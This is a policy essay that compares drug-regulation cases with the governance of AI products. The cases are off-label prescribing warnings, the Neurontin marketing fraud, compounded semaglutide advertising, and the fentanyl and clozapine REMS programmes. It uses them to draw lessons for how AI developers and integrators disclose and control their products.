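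Chansky and colleagues, two of whom worked at the FDA, interviewed 35 cancer doctors and 35 primary care doctors about studies that go against an off-label use. Of the 70 doctors, 63 said they prescribed off-label, and about two-thirds of those 63 had never seen unfavourable data on such a use. The interviewers then showed each doctor a short report on imiquimod, a skin cream, as an off-label treatment for an early form of skin cancer. They tried three versions of a notice at the top, all of which stated that the FDA had not approved the use. The fullest added that another study had found the cancer returning in 9.6% of patients within three years, and that a tenth of its patients had dropped out because of side effects. The vaguest added only that other results "may not support the conclusion(s) displayed here".

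The doctors preferred the full version, and most said it would make them less likely to prescribe the cream for that purpose. They found the vague version unhelpful and confusing. The study recorded only what 70 volunteers said in an interview, and nobody checked their prescriptions afterwards, but it is still a useful hint for anyone writing a model card. Google DeepMind's line that Gemini 3 Pro may hallucinate resembles the vague notice, while the Norwegian students' 53.2% detection rate on non-academic text is closer to the full one.

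### Warnings that did change prescribing

Some warnings have worked, particularly when they reached people who were making a decision. *Impact of a web-based clinical information system on cisapride drug interactions* (McMullin, Reichley and colleagues, 1999) describes a hospital whose commercial software did not check newly marketed drugs and whose staff sometimes overrode its alerts. The hospital added a second system that read each patient's prescriptions and laboratory results and raised another alert when staff had overridden the first. The share of cisapride orders involving a dangerous combination fell from 9.0% in the two years before the change to 3.1% in the two years after, and the average duration of these combinations fell from 4.1 days to 1.6.

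This was another before-and-after comparison without a control group, and warnings about cisapride were also spreading in those years. The drop is still much larger than the two points that Smalley and colleagues measured. The hospital told staff about a particular patient when they could act, while the letter relied on doctors to remember a long list. Integrators of AI products have the same opportunity as the hospital because they design the screen on which users read the output. They could stop a detector from scoring marketing texts, or show the lower accuracy figure beside the score.

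Repeated warnings have had less effect. Troglitazone was a diabetes drug that could damage the liver, and the FDA intervened four times to make doctors test patients' livers. According to Worst Pills, Best Pills, a consumer publication on drug safety, the share of patients who had some testing before treatment rose from 15% to 44.6%. Only 13% were still being tested after five months of continuous use, and fewer than 5% had all the tests the FDA required, which included monthly ones during treatment.

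A warning can also change prescribing too much. In 2004, the FDA ordered a boxed warning on antidepressants after it pooled short trials in children and adolescents. About 4% of those taking the drugs had suicidal thoughts or behaviour, compared with 2% of those taking a placebo, and nobody in the trials died by suicide. Prescribing to young people then fell, and some researchers argue that depressed teenagers went without treatment and that suicide attempts rose. Others reply that the evidence for a rise relies on indirect measures of suicide attempts, such as poisonings with psychiatric drugs, and that other changes in the same years could explain it. The dispute is hard to settle because there is no comparison group of similar patients unaffected by the warning and the publicity around it.

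Cisapride's withdrawal also had an unintended effect. *Changes in related drug class utilization after market withdrawal* (2002) reports that use of metoclopramide rose after cisapride left the market, although by less than cisapride's use had fallen. Metoclopramide, which left Gladys Mensing and Julie Demahy with a severe movement disorder, has more serious side effects than cisapride. A limit on one product may send people to a worse one, and a developer's restrictions could similarly push an integrator to a less careful developer's model.

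### China's demand for evidence

China has tried to regulate prescribers directly, a task US federal law mostly leaves to the states. Under Article 29 of the National People's Congress' *Medical Practitioners Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021), doctors may use a drug in ways its package insert does not cover when there is no effective or better treatment, or in other special circumstances. Evidence must support the use, and the patient must give explicit consent. Hospitals must set up a system to check whether prescriptions are appropriate.

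In *Analysis and management of off-label drug use in obstetrics Department*, Gao, Yang and colleagues (2024) reviewed prescriptions from before and after the change at a maternity hospital in Lianyungang, in eastern China. They judged 8.3% of off-label outpatient prescriptions and 30.0% of off-label inpatient cases unreasonable in the first half of 2021, compared with 2.5% and 9.0% in the first half of 2022.

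Liang and Cai (2025), in *Off-label drug use in China after the Physician Law (2021)*, take this as a sign of better compliance after the law, but it is weak evidence that the law caused the improvement. The hospital introduced its own review procedure between the two samples, which could explain the whole change. According to NPC Observer's *Physicians Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021), the law took effect on 1 March 2022, so two of the six months in the second sample came before it. Gao and colleagues also worked in the hospital's pharmacy department, studied a single department and had no comparison hospital. The fall is large enough that the review procedure probably had some effect, but it is unclear how much of the fall the new law caused.

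Other Chinese hospitals have less evidence for their off-label prescribing. Liang and Cai collected 28 studies of practice since 2021, and in one of them 62% of off-label prescriptions at an obstetrics and gynaecology clinic in Bengbu lacked sufficient evidence. The reviewers there accepted only high-grade research, so a stricter standard may explain part of the gap with Lianyungang. In a survey of 415 hospitals in Guizhou province, 63% required patients' consent to off-label use and 48% had an internal review procedure. Neither the survey researchers nor the courts had looked at whether a better treatment was available, though that is one of the law's conditions.

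Liang and Cai also read 46 court judgments on off-label prescribing, 41 of which held the hospital liable. Only five of the 46 concerned treatment given after the law was passed, and the hospital lost all five. The courts usually accepted only Chinese textbooks and official guidelines as evidence, while hospitals also relied on foreign labels and journal trials, so a doctor could satisfy the hospital's reviewers and still lose in court. Any requirement that AI companies hold evidence for their claims would have the same problem unless someone decided beforehand what evidence was good enough.

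### Ignorance and disregard

A doctor can disregard a limitation only if they know about it, and prescribing records don't show what anyone knew. Some of the cisapride cases are still fairly easy to classify. Hospital staff who overrode an alert had been shown the warning. In the New England claims, the same pharmacy dispensed both drugs in most of the dangerous pairs, so it had the information it needed to notice the interaction, whether a pharmacist saw the problem and let it pass or nobody checked.

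For patients with a listed illness, it is harder to tell where the warning failed. Their doctors had probably received the letter, but a doctor might have thrown it away unopened, or read it in June and forgotten it by November, when a patient with heart failure complained of heartburn. An alert on the prescribing screen might help such a doctor much more than another letter would.

Much of the off-label prescribing outside cancer and paediatrics looks more like ignorance than disregard. The doctors in Chen's survey often did not know what the FDA had approved, and most of those whom Chansky and colleagues interviewed had never seen the studies that counted against their off-label uses. The unfavourable evidence was lost before it reached them. A few had seen such evidence and prescribed the drug anyway, most often because the patient had no other options. This was disregard, but it may well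 have been good medicine. A rule against prescribing a drug despite any known limitation would stop these doctors as well as careless ones.

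## Neurontin and compounded semaglutide: sellers who claimed more than the label

Doctors may not know what a drug's label covers because nobody has told them, but the maker of the epilepsy drug Neurontin (gabapentin) also misled them. The FDA approved Neurontin in December 1993 only as an addition to other drugs in people with epilepsy. According to the Department of Justice's *Warner-Lambert to Pay $430 Million* (2004), Warner-Lambert promoted it through its Parke-Davis division for pain, migraine, bipolar disorder, attention deficit disorder, restless legs and several other conditions. By the end of the 1990s, unapproved uses made up nearly nine in ten Neurontin prescriptions, according to UCSF's *Drug company documents, now on web, reveal hidden marketing campaign* (2006). Among the 160 common drugs that Radley and colleagues studied, the share was about one in five.

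Warner-Lambert could have asked the FDA to approve some of these uses. It decided not to, because Neurontin's patent would soon expire and it hoped to win approval for a successor drug. If Neurontin were approved for pain, for example, cheap generic copies could compete with the successor as pain treatments. For some uses, the company also had evidence that Neurontin didn't work. The FDA had rejected it as a sole treatment for epilepsy, and in one study of bipolar disorder a placebo did as well or better.

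### Promotion that looked like science

Steinman, Bero and colleagues (2006), in *Narrative review*, reconstructed the Neurontin campaign from about 8,000 pages of court documents, mostly from 1994 to 1998. They found that Parke-Davis did much of its promotion through activities that doctors normally regard as independent, such as courses, research and journal articles.

Parke-Davis identified influential doctors, paid them to speak or consult, and helped them take part in gabapentin research. It paid others to attend "consultants meetings", some of them in Hawaii or at the 1996 Atlanta Olympics, where they did little consulting and heard talks about unapproved uses. It also paid some doctors to let sales representatives sit in on patient visits and suggest treatments.

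Parke-Davis also gave "unrestricted educational grants" to outside firms that ran accredited courses for doctors. Some of these firms were helping with its marketing strategy at the same time. At least once, when a speaker planned to say something unfavourable, the company planted people in the audience to ask questions that would bring out the drug's benefits.

Parke-Davis also used research to market Neurontin. One large trial, STEPS, was meant to make doctors comfortable with doses above the approved range. According to Psychiatric News' *When Drug Marketing Masqueraded as Scientific Study*, several of the company's strategic plans listed the trial, rather than its expected findings, as a key marketing tool. Parke-Davis also paid communication companies to write articles for medical journals and planned to suppress unfavourable results.

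Vedula and colleagues later compared the company's internal trial plans with what it published. Their study, which the New England Journal of Medicine summarised for doctors, covered 21 company-sponsored trials in migraine, bipolar disorder and pain. In eight of the published trials, the reported main outcome differed from the planned one. A company that picks its main outcome after seeing the data can make a failed trial look like a success.

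The documents are not neutral evidence. The plaintiff in a lawsuit against the company submitted most of them, and three of the four researchers who wrote the 2006 review had been unpaid expert witnesses for the plaintiff. However, the documents are largely the company's own records, and Warner-Lambert pleaded guilty to the underlying offence.

The number of prescriptions the campaign caused is harder to determine. Sales to the Department of Veterans Affairs rose from $287,000 in 1994 to $43.2 million in 2002. But Neurontin went on sale only in 1994, and sales of any successful new drug would have risen steeply. The Department of Justice accepted that the illegal marketing did not produce all of the off-label sales.

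The campaign is also a problem for the learned intermediary doctrine, which relies on doctors to judge a drug for themselves. A doctor who distrusted sales representatives and relied instead on courses, journals and respected colleagues could have encountered the company's message in all three.

### A whistleblower and the False Claims Act

The case began with David Franklin, a former "medical liaison" at the company. Liaisons presented themselves to doctors as scientific experts, often falsely. In 1996, Franklin sued under the federal False Claims Act, which lets a private person sue on behalf of a defrauded government and keep a share of the money recovered. A company that violates the law can owe up to three times the government's loss.

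The law punishes false claims for payment, so Franklin had to link the company's marketing to public money. The link was Medicaid, which generally pays for an off-label prescription only if one of the reference works named in federal law supports the use. The government alleged that Warner-Lambert had used false statements and illegal payments to get doctors to write prescriptions that Medicaid should not have covered.

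In May 2004, the company agreed to pay $430 million, including a $240 million criminal fine for misbranding Neurontin and selling an unapproved new drug. The federal government and the states received $152 million for Medicaid's losses, and $38 million settled consumer claims. Franklin received about $24.6 million, equal to roughly 16% of the Medicaid payments. The Arizona Attorney General (2004) announced that $28 million of the consumer money would fund a programme to correct what prescribers had been told.

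A reward of this kind helps regulators because it encourages employees to report what a company's staff tell doctors, which the FDA cannot learn from reading a label. The same is probably true of AI products, since sales staff may promise more in a meeting than they do on the website. But the law applies only where public money is involved. It could reach a company that misled a hospital into billing the government wrongly, but not one that only oversold its product to a private law firm.

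### Whether the penalty deterred

Neurontin brought in $2.7 billion in the year before the plea, according to KFF Health News' *Pfizer Formally Pleads Guilty to Fraud in Whistleblower Lawsuit*. The whole settlement therefore equaled about two months of sales. UCSF (2009) reports that US sales grew from $93 million in 1995 to nearly $3 billion in 2004, mostly through off-label uses.

The penalty was not trivial, since sales are not profit and the criminal fine was more than one and a half times the $150 million loss named in the plea agreement. But a company deciding whether to break the rules would also consider how likely it was to be prosecuted. Two of the researchers who had studied the documents, Landefeld and Steinman, argued that the campaign was typical of the industry and that prosecutors rarely brought such cases. If they were right, a company could reasonably have expected to pay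 no penalty.

The penalty also fell largely on people who had not run the campaign. Pfizer bought Warner-Lambert in 2000, after the conduct covered by the criminal charges. By January 2004 it had set aside $427 million for the settlement, according to California Healthline's *Pfizer Agrees To Settle Neurontin Whistleblower Lawsuit for $430 Million* (2004). Pfizer kept its right to sell to government health programmes. Losing that right would have cost it far more than the fine, but would also have cut off patients who needed its other drugs.

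In 2004, Pfizer agreed to a compliance programme meant to detect off-label marketing. In 2009, it agreed to pay $2.3 billion to settle a new case about the promotion of several drugs, mainly the painkiller Bextra. The civil claims, which Pfizer did not admit, also covered Lyrica, the successor that Warner-Lambert had wanted to protect from generic copies of Neurontin. Some of the conduct predated the 2004 settlement, but it is hard to see much deterrence in this record.

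Gabapentin prescribing did not fall back to its approved uses either. Generic versions took over most of the market from late 2004, leaving Pfizer with little reason to promote the drug. Yet Goodman and Brett, two doctors writing in the New England Journal of Medicine in 2017, reported that US prescriptions had risen from 39 million in 2012 to 64 million in 2016. They suggested that doctors were looking for alternatives to opioid painkillers. Some of this use was well founded, since the FDA had approved gabapentin in 2002 for nerve pain after shingles. But prescribing habits that a company helped to create can continue after the company loses interest in them, and even after a $28 million programme to correct them.

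### Truthful claims about unapproved uses

Prosecutors have since had less freedom to bring such cases. Earlier free-speech rulings had already left no "bright line" between legal promotion and improper off-label activity, according to the trade publication Pink Sheet (2004), and a federal appeals court made the distinction even less clear in *United States v. Caronia* (2012).

Alfred Caronia sold Xyrem, a powerful sedative approved for symptoms of the sleep disorder narcolepsy. A doctor cooperating with investigators recorded him recommending it for unapproved uses, including fibromyalgia, a chronic pain condition. A jury convicted Caronia of conspiring to put a misbranded drug on the market. An appeals court threw out the conviction, two votes to one.

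The government argued that it had used Caronia's speech only as evidence of what the company intended the drug for, and had not punished the speech. The majority concluded from how prosecutors presented the case that they had prosecuted the speech itself. It also found the restriction hard to justify, because doctors may lawfully prescribe Xyrem for fibromyalgia and stopping the maker from discussing that use withholds information from the people entitled to act on it. The government had other options, such as warnings or limits on off-label prescribing.

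The dissenting judge, Debra Ann Livingston, replied that a company free to promote a drug for any use has little reason to prove that it works for more than one. Warner-Lambert's decision not to seek approval for new uses supports this worry, although the company made that decision while the ban was in force.

*Caronia* binds federal courts only in New York, Connecticut and Vermont, and it protects only speech that is truthful and not misleading. Much of the Neurontin campaign would still be illegal, because the company told doctors that the drug worked for conditions where its own evidence showed otherwise. It would be harder to prosecute a representative who accurately described one favourable trial and left out two unfavourable ones, because each statement would be true and the prosecutor would have to persuade a jury that the whole was misleading.

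In January 2025, the FDA issued final guidance on what companies may tell doctors about unapproved uses. It covers journal articles, treatment guidelines, textbook material and companies' presentations of published studies. The studies must be scientifically sound. The company should state that the FDA has not approved the use, include the approved label, and disclose the study's limitations and the authors' financial ties to the company. It should keep this material separate from its advertising and avoid persuasive marketing techniques. If a company does all this, the FDA does not intend to treat the communication by itself as evidence that the company is selling the drug for a new use.

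The guidance is not binding, but it is a sensible compromise. It lets a seller make claims beyond the label if the seller also presents the evidence and its weaknesses. The doctors Chansky and colleagues interviewed preferred that kind of notice to a vague one. The main weakness is that doctors can assess only public studies, so a company that hides trials with unfavorable results could follow the guidance closely and still mislead them.

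### A new product sold on another company's evidence

Warner-Lambert oversold its own drug, whereas sellers of compounded weight-loss drugs base their claims on trials of another company's drug. Novo Nordisk developed semaglutide, a GLP-1 drug that treats diabetes and reduces appetite, and sells it as Ozempic, Rybelsus and Wegovy. Eli Lilly's tirzepatide, sold as Mounjaro and Zepbound, is a close rival.

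Compounding is when a pharmacist or doctor mixes or alters a drug's ingredients to suit a particular patient, for example by leaving out a dye that causes an allergic reaction. The FDA does not review compounded drugs before sale, but pharmacies generally may not make what are essentially copies of drugs already on the market. There is an exception for drugs on the FDA's shortage list, according to FDA Law Blog's *The Government’s Warning Shot?* Semaglutide injections went onto the list in 2022, and online health companies built large businesses on compounded versions. The FDA declared the shortage over in February 2025, but many sellers kept selling them. Novo estimated that a million people were taking compounded GLP-1 drugs in 2025, according to BioSpace's *FDA Sends 30 Warning Letters To Continue Clampdown on Compounded GLP-1s*.

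The compounding pharmacies and telehealth companies that sell semaglutide are together in much the same position as an AI integrator. The pharmacy chooses the strength, often adds an ingredient such as vitamin B12, and produces an injection that Novo Nordisk has never tested. The telehealth company, which connects patients with doctors online, then advertises the injection, often under its own brand. A doctor who prescribes Ozempic off-label, by contrast, does not change the drug.

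A compounded product can be worse than the original for reasons unrelated to semaglutide. The FDA (2026) wrote in a warning letter to Boothwyn Pharmacy that the company had shipped a tirzepatide mixture that failed sterility testing and semaglutide whose strength differed from the label. Novo's clinical trials could not have revealed either fault.

The comparison is weaker on the supply side. Compounders generally buy semaglutide from other manufacturers, so Novo has no contract through which to set conditions. An integrator that uses a commercial AI model normally has to accept the developer's terms.

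### Warning letters and reworded claims

Fortune (2025) reported that the FDA posted more than 100 letters to drug makers and online prescribers in September 2025. The FDA's *directmeds.com, Inc. dba DirectMeds* (2025) is typical of those about compounding. DirectMeds had advertised that its compounded semaglutide "contains the same active ingredient as branded semaglutide". The FDA objected that this claim implied the product was the same as an approved drug, which made the claim misleading and the drug misbranded. It did not dispute that the active ingredient was the same.

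This test is stricter than literal truth, which suits the problem because a true claim can still mislead. The FDA approves a finished formulation made in a particular way, but a buyer who reads "same active ingredient" will probably assume the rest is equivalent too. An AI company that advertises the test scores of the model inside its product invites a similar assumption about the product.

Hims & Hers, a large telehealth company that received one of the letters, replied that its website and other customer materials said compounded treatments lacked FDA approval, according to The Hill's *FDA takes aim at Hims & Hers, weight loss drugs*. A disclaimer is better than nothing, but readers may stop after the main claim and never see it.

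According to a 2026 commentary in Pharmacy Times, the September letters felt like "compliance theater" because most sellers continued as before. In February 2026, the FDA announced it would restrict supplies of the ingredients and threatened seizures and court orders. It sent 30 more letters to telehealth companies in March.

 

The March letters objected to claims that the compounded drug was the same as the approved one. They also objected that some companies had put their own name on the drug without qualification, which implied that they had made it. A patient who doesn't know which pharmacy made an injection cannot look up that pharmacy's record.

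Bloomberg Government's *FDA Warns Companies Over Misleading Claims of GLP-1 Copycats* (2026) reported another 25 FDA letters in June. By then, some sellers were advertising "clinically studied ingredients" or an "FDA-approved pharmacy". Both phrases promote the product by citing the credentials of its ingredients or the pharmacy, which suggests that sellers will keep finding new wording when a regulator objects to particular phrases.

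In September 2026, the FDA went beyond advertising in a letter to Empower Pharmacy, a large compounder in Houston. CBS News' *Will an FDA crackdown curb access to cheaper GLP-1 weight-loss drugs?* reports that the agency accused it of making copies in "inordinate amounts". Empower had added vitamins to semaglutide and tirzepatide, and its prescriptions recorded that the change made a significant difference to the patient. According to a Taiwanese news report, *美FDA警示Empower Pharmacy複方用藥 503A藥局合規性受嚴格檢視* (康, 2026), the FDA doubted this because the same justification appeared in large numbers of prescriptions and the volume of production suggested a pretext. The FDA also criticised telehealth platforms' preset menus, which can steer doctors to a choice already made for them.

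### Why rivals struggle in court

Novo and Lilly have also sued sellers under the Lanham Act, a federal law that lets a business sue over false advertising that harms it. Stocktwits' *US Judge Upholds FDA Decision To Remove Wegovy, Ozempic From Shortage List* reports that Novo said in spring 2025 it had filed nearly 120 suits in 34 states. The results have been mixed.

Novo's suit against the telehealth company Zealthy failed at the first stage in July 2026, though the judge allowed Novo to try again. Zealthy had advertised that medications containing semaglutide "have shown 15-20% average weight loss", and Novo objected that Zealthy had run no trials of its compounded version. Judge Carter (2026), in *Opinion and Order*, held that this showed only a lack of evidence for the claim, whereas a competitor has to show that the claim is false or misleading.

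Under this rule, the seller who has done the least testing is the hardest to sue, because if nobody has tested a product, a rival has no results to contradict the seller's claims. Novo could test the compounded drugs itself, but the mixtures vary from one pharmacy to another. The FTC is better placed, because it can require a seller to hold evidence before making a claim.

Carter also saw nothing false in the statement that semaglutide is the active ingredient in Wegovy, which Novo had confirmed in its complaint. The FDA had treated much the same claim as misbranding ten months earlier. The two positions are compatible because Carter would have accepted evidence that the advertisements had confused customers. Novo offered none, and might do better with a customer survey.

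Lilly had a similar difficulty with Fella, a telehealth company that sold an oral form of tirzepatide. *drug makers face rocky road in making claims against sellers* (Tushnet, 2026), a law professor's account of three such cases, describes the allegations. One of Fella's websites advertised an average weight loss of 22.5% on the oral product. Lilly alleged that the figure came from its own trial of the injected drug, and that nobody had run a clinical trial of the oral form. Fella's founder had written on Reddit that the oral version was slightly less effective. The judge rejected the challenge to the weight-loss figures, partly because Fella had not told customers where they came from. Lilly could proceed only with its challenge to Fella's claim that its treatment plans were "personalized".

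Another telehealth company, Mochi Health, did cite Lilly's trials, and in April 2026 a different judge let Lilly's case go ahead. This case was different, Tushnet (2026) explains in *compounding pharmacies lose a round with Lilly on personalized medicine*, because Lilly only had to allege that Mochi had led customers to believe the trials had tested compounded tirzepatide, which a court can check by reading the trials. Lilly did not have to prove that Mochi's product worked less well. The outcome makes sense in Mochi's case but gives other sellers a bad incentive, because a company may be safer using a figure without naming its source than citing it.

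Judges also disagree about the doctor's role. In the cases against the telehealth companies Willow and Amble, the courts held that the doctor's prescription, not the advertising, caused the patient to take the compounded drug. This is the logic of the learned intermediary doctrine, here used to protect a seller from a competitor. Tushnet doubts this reasoning, because these services exist to connect patients with doctors who prescribe what the service offers. Lilly alleged that Willow's questionnaire recommended Willow's drug regardless of the patient's answers. The judge in the Mochi case reasoned, more realistically, that patients who have seen an advertisement may ask their doctor for the product.

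In February 2026, Novo sued Hims & Hers over its patent on semaglutide, its first such suit against a compounder, as Bloomberg Government's *Novo Says It's Suing Hims to Halt Obesity Drug Copycats* (2026) reported. This was a stronger claim because Novo no longer had to prove anything about customers' beliefs. The companies settled a month later. Hims agreed to stop advertising compounded GLP-1 drugs, according to HMP Global Learning Network (2026), and Novo agreed to let it sell the branded ones. Novo dropped the suit but kept the right to refile it.

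The deal changed the behaviour of one large seller, probably because Novo could offer Hims a product as well as threaten it. Other sellers have continued. In *‘Selling and marketing snake oil’*, Pifer Parduhn (2026) reported in November that telehealth companies were still building lucrative businesses on compounded weight-loss drugs, more than a year after the first letters.

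## Fentanyl for cancer pain: conditions attached to supply

Guilty pleas, warning letters and lawsuits come after a company has sold a drug. For some dangerous drugs, the FDA can act earlier, by letting pharmacies dispense them only if the people in the chain have met certain conditions. Congress gave it this power in 2007, after heart attacks and strokes among people taking the painkiller Vioxx. The conditions form a Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS), which the drug's maker designs and runs and the FDA approves.

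A mild REMS may require only a leaflet for patients or letters to doctors. Under the U.S. Code's *Risk evaluation and mitigation strategies*, the FDA can also require special training for prescribers, certification for pharmacies, or a particular laboratory result before a patient receives the drug. It may impose these stricter conditions only on a drug that it would otherwise refuse to approve or would withdraw, and they must not unduly burden patients' access. The stricter conditions are meant for cases where the label is not enough, as when boxed warnings failed to keep cisapride from patients with heart failure.

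### How the fentanyl programme worked

Transmucosal immediate-release fentanyl (TIRF) products are lozenges, tablets, films and sprays that release fentanyl, a very strong opioid, through the lining of the mouth or nose. The FDA approved them only for sudden bursts of pain in cancer patients who already take other opioids around the clock. These patients are tolerant to opioids, which the label defines as having taken at least 60 mg of oral morphine a day, or the equivalent, for a week or longer. Any dose can fatally suppress breathing in someone without that tolerance.

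The makers first tried to manage this risk mainly through education and packaging. According to an FDA briefing document (2018), Cephalon applied in 2007 to sell one of its two fentanyl products for chronic pain unrelated to cancer. The FDA's outside advisers learned that patients treated for migraine and back pain had died, and that doctors were prescribing the drug to growing numbers of people without opioid tolerance. They voted 17 to 3 against the new use and recommended that doctors and patients register. The FDA then required all the makers to run a shared REMS, which began in March 2012.

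*Development of Federally Mandated Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategies (REMS)* (Pergolizzi, Gharibo and colleagues, 2013) describes the conditions for supplying transmucosal immediate-release fentanyl (TIRF) products. A doctor who wanted to prescribe them to outpatients had to read the training material, pass a knowledge test and sign an enrolment form, then repeat all this every two years. A pharmacy had to appoint a pharmacist to train its staff and connect its computer to the programme. Distributors agreed to ship only to enrolled pharmacies. The programme enrolled patients automatically with their first prescription, but the doctor and patient also had to sign an agreement about the risks and send it in within ten working days. Until it arrived, the patient could have at most three prescriptions.

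Pharmacists submitted each prescription over the network they already used for insurance claims, and the programme's database authorised or rejected it. Hospital inpatients were exempt from most of these requirements, since only the hospital's pharmacy had to enrol. The makers reported to the FDA after six months, after a year, and every year after that.

The database could block a prescription if the doctor had not enrolled or the agreement was missing, but it did not check whether the patient was tolerant to opioids. The programme relied instead on the doctor signing a form that originally stated "My patient is opioid tolerant". Some doctors and the makers complained that this restricted medical judgment, so in November 2013 the FDA replaced it with a weaker statement that the doctor understood what tolerance meant. A doctor could truthfully sign the new version for a patient who had never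 taken an opioid.

### What the yearly reports showed

*Assessment of the FDA Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy*, a 2019 study by Rollman, Heyward and colleagues in the medical journal JAMA, examined how the makers and the FDA had managed the programme. The researchers obtained 4,877 pages of FDA documents through a freedom-of-information request, including the makers' reports from 2012 to 2017 and the agency's replies.

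In the makers' surveys, 87% of prescribers knew not to give TIRF products to patients without opioid tolerance after the programme's first year, and 92% knew after five years. These figures probably make the programme look more effective than it was. The makers paid each respondent $125 and closed each survey at about 300 replies, so only 5.8% of the prescribers they contacted took part.

Prescription records gave a much worse picture. For the December 2015 report, the makers checked whether each patient had collected enough of another opioid in the week before starting a TIRF product. Rollman and colleagues report that 12,916 of 25,322 patients (51%) had not, while the FDA's briefing document gives 42% for the same report. A year later the makers repeated the analysis for each product, and the share of patients who had not collected enough ranged from 34.6% to 55.4%. The method may misclassify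 some patients, such as those who received their opioids in hospital, and the FDA asked the makers to validate it, but such errors would have to be very common to account for a third of the patients.

After four years, 34% of responding prescribers said they gave TIRF products to opioid-tolerant patients with chronic pain unrelated to cancer, a use that was off-label but not forbidden by the label. An FDA reviewer had written that it was "not clear if this represents a knowledge deficit or a disagreement". The agency had asked the makers in August 2014 to add a survey question about doctors' reasons, and asked again a year later when they had not. When the makers added it, doctors mostly cited the drug's effectiveness, its speed or the failure of other medicines. That looks like disagreement, though in the following survey 18% of prescribers wrongly believed that the FDA had approved the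 use.

The programme also had a plan for dealing with doctors who broke its rules, up to removing them. Prescribing to a patient without opioid tolerance counted as a violation, but the makers' reports up to 2016 listed no cases of it and no prescribers removed for it. The plan relied on calls to the programme's helpline, voluntary reports and the enrolment database, none of which was likely to reveal a patient's earlier prescriptions. Missing forms were easier to find, and in the year to October 2017 the makers identified 28 prescribers who each had at least five patients without a completed agreement.

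### Five years from the figure to the fix

The FDA received the 51% figure in December 2015. In November 2016 it asked for more detailed analysis, and in December 2017 it concluded that the programme was not meeting its overall goal. It then asked the makers for further studies. The stricter rules took effect in March 2021, more than five years after the FDA received the figure. The law let the FDA demand changes at any time and normally gave makers 120 days to propose them.

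The HHS Office of Inspector General's *FDA's Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategies* (2020) attributed this delay partly to the FDA's insistence on scientifically robust data, which led the agency to spend years improving the makers' reports. That standard suits drug approval, but here it left thousands of patients exposed while the agency refined an estimate that was alarming even at its lower end. The FDA also worried that cancer patients would lose a treatment they needed, a burden Rollman and colleagues did not measure.

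The makers had little reason to hurry, because they earned money from the prescriptions they were supposed to police. In May 2019, a federal jury found executives of Insys, one of the companies in the shared programme, guilty of bribing medical practitioners to prescribe its fentanyl spray, Subsys, off-label. The FDA could have fined a maker for violating the REMS or treated its drug as misbranded, but by September 2019 it had not found any violation. The makers could follow every step of the programme even when the label excluded a large share of the patients.

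Rollman and colleagues' figures all come from after the launch, so they cannot show whether the programme reduced misuse. Fleischman, Auth and colleagues (2019), in *Association of a Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy Program With Transmucosal Fentanyl*, compared prescriptions before and after the launch, using Medicare data from 2010 to 2014. TIRF prescriptions dropped by 27% at the launch, then began rising again about a year later. Before the launch, about 30% of first prescriptions went to patients without known tolerance. That share fell by more than a fifth and kept falling. Fleischman and colleagues counted patients as tolerant more readily than the makers did, which may explain why their starting figure is lower.

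The conditions probably helped somewhat with opioid tolerance, which the training stressed. They did much less to limit the drug to patients with cancer. Sixty-seven percent of the patients had no cancer diagnosis in the year of their prescription, and the share of prescriptions going to such patients did not clearly change.

A second opioid REMS, for long-acting opioids, shows that a programme without a checkpoint can achieve little. The FDA relied mainly on voluntary training for prescribers. By the third yearly report, the makers had trained 37,512 prescribers against a target of 80,000. The FDA could not tell whether the programme reduced harm, and in 2018 it changed the goal from reducing harm to educating prescribers. *Assessment of Potentially Inappropriate Prescribing of Opioid Analgesics Requiring Prior Opioid Tolerance* (2020) examined 153,385 episodes of treatment with opioids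 labelled only for tolerant patients, including some long-acting ones. In more than half, insurance claims and health records contained no evidence of tolerance.

### A stricter check, then no product

The FDA ordered changes to the fentanyl programme in March 2019. Brennan (2019), in *FDA Takes First Steps to Modify TIRF REMS Program*, reported that the changes followed a meeting of the agency's advisers and the JAMA study, published a month before. The FDA's *Questions and Answers* lists the changes the agency approved in December 2020. Prescribers had to document the patient's tolerance with every outpatient prescription, and pharmacies had to verify it before dispensing, for example by checking the state's database of opioid prescriptions. Every outpatient also joined a registry, so that the makers and the FDA could track overdoses and misuse.

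The check was now for opioid tolerance, which determined whether the drug was safe. The Inspector General still objected that the new goals no longer limited the drugs to "appropriate patients", meaning those with cancer, and might therefore encourage off-label use. The FDA replied that it had never meant the programme to prevent off-label prescribing, only to keep the drugs from people without tolerance.

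It is hard to know how well the stricter check worked, because the market was disappearing. Pharmacies dispensed about 167,000 TIRF prescriptions in 2010 and 40,000 in 2017. In August 2024, the makers announced that they would stop production at the end of September, when fewer than 150 patients were still taking the products. The FDA had not asked them to stop. Wider alarm about opioids and changes in insurance may explain much of the decline, but the conditions may also have contributed. For prescriptions the system initially rejected, the average wait rose from about two days in the 2013 report to seven in the early 2018 report.

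### Clozapine and the cost of refusing

The FDA explicitly weighed this kind of drawback with clozapine, an antipsychotic for people with severe schizophrenia whom other drugs have not helped. Clozapine can cause severe neutropenia, a steep drop in certain white blood cells that leaves patients open to fatal infections. Under its REMS, doctors had to report patients' blood counts before a pharmacy could dispense the drug. This check was better designed than the early fentanyl one because a low count is itself the danger. But a missing report could stop the supply even when the patient's blood was normal.

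*Information on Clozapine* reports that the FDA stopped expecting anyone to take part in the clozapine REMS on 24 February 2025 and formally removed it on 13 June. The FDA (2025) explained that the risk remained, but that more doctors understood it than in 1989, when the drug was approved, and that the label, with its boxed warning, was sufficient. Patients and caregivers had told the agency's advisers that the programme sometimes kept them from getting the drug. The agency had also reviewed studies covering 20 years of use in different health systems. It still recommends the same blood tests.

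The decision depends on doctors continuing to test without anyone checking. There is reason to doubt they will, because doctors neglected the required liver tests for troglitazone, but blood tests have been part of clozapine treatment for decades. The FDA's advisers mostly agreed that testing should continue and that the paperwork was no longer necessary.

### Which controls an AI developer keeps

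A developer that runs a model on its own servers has at least as much control over supply as the pharmacy does. Every request from an integrator's product reaches those servers under a customer account, and the developer can refuse the request or close the account. It can also screen customers beforehand, as OpenAI does by requiring its approval for reselling access.

The developer's requirements at that checkpoint matter as much as the checkpoint itself. A customer who accepts a usage policy confirms that they understand the rules, roughly as doctors did after 2013. Under a closer equivalent of the 2021 fentanyl rule, an integrator that sells medical software, for example, would have to submit error rates from its own tests before getting full access, and again after major changes. Workado ran no tests of its detector, so it would have had nothing to submit. The clozapine case suggests dropping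 this requirement once testing has become routine, because it would also delay careful integrators.

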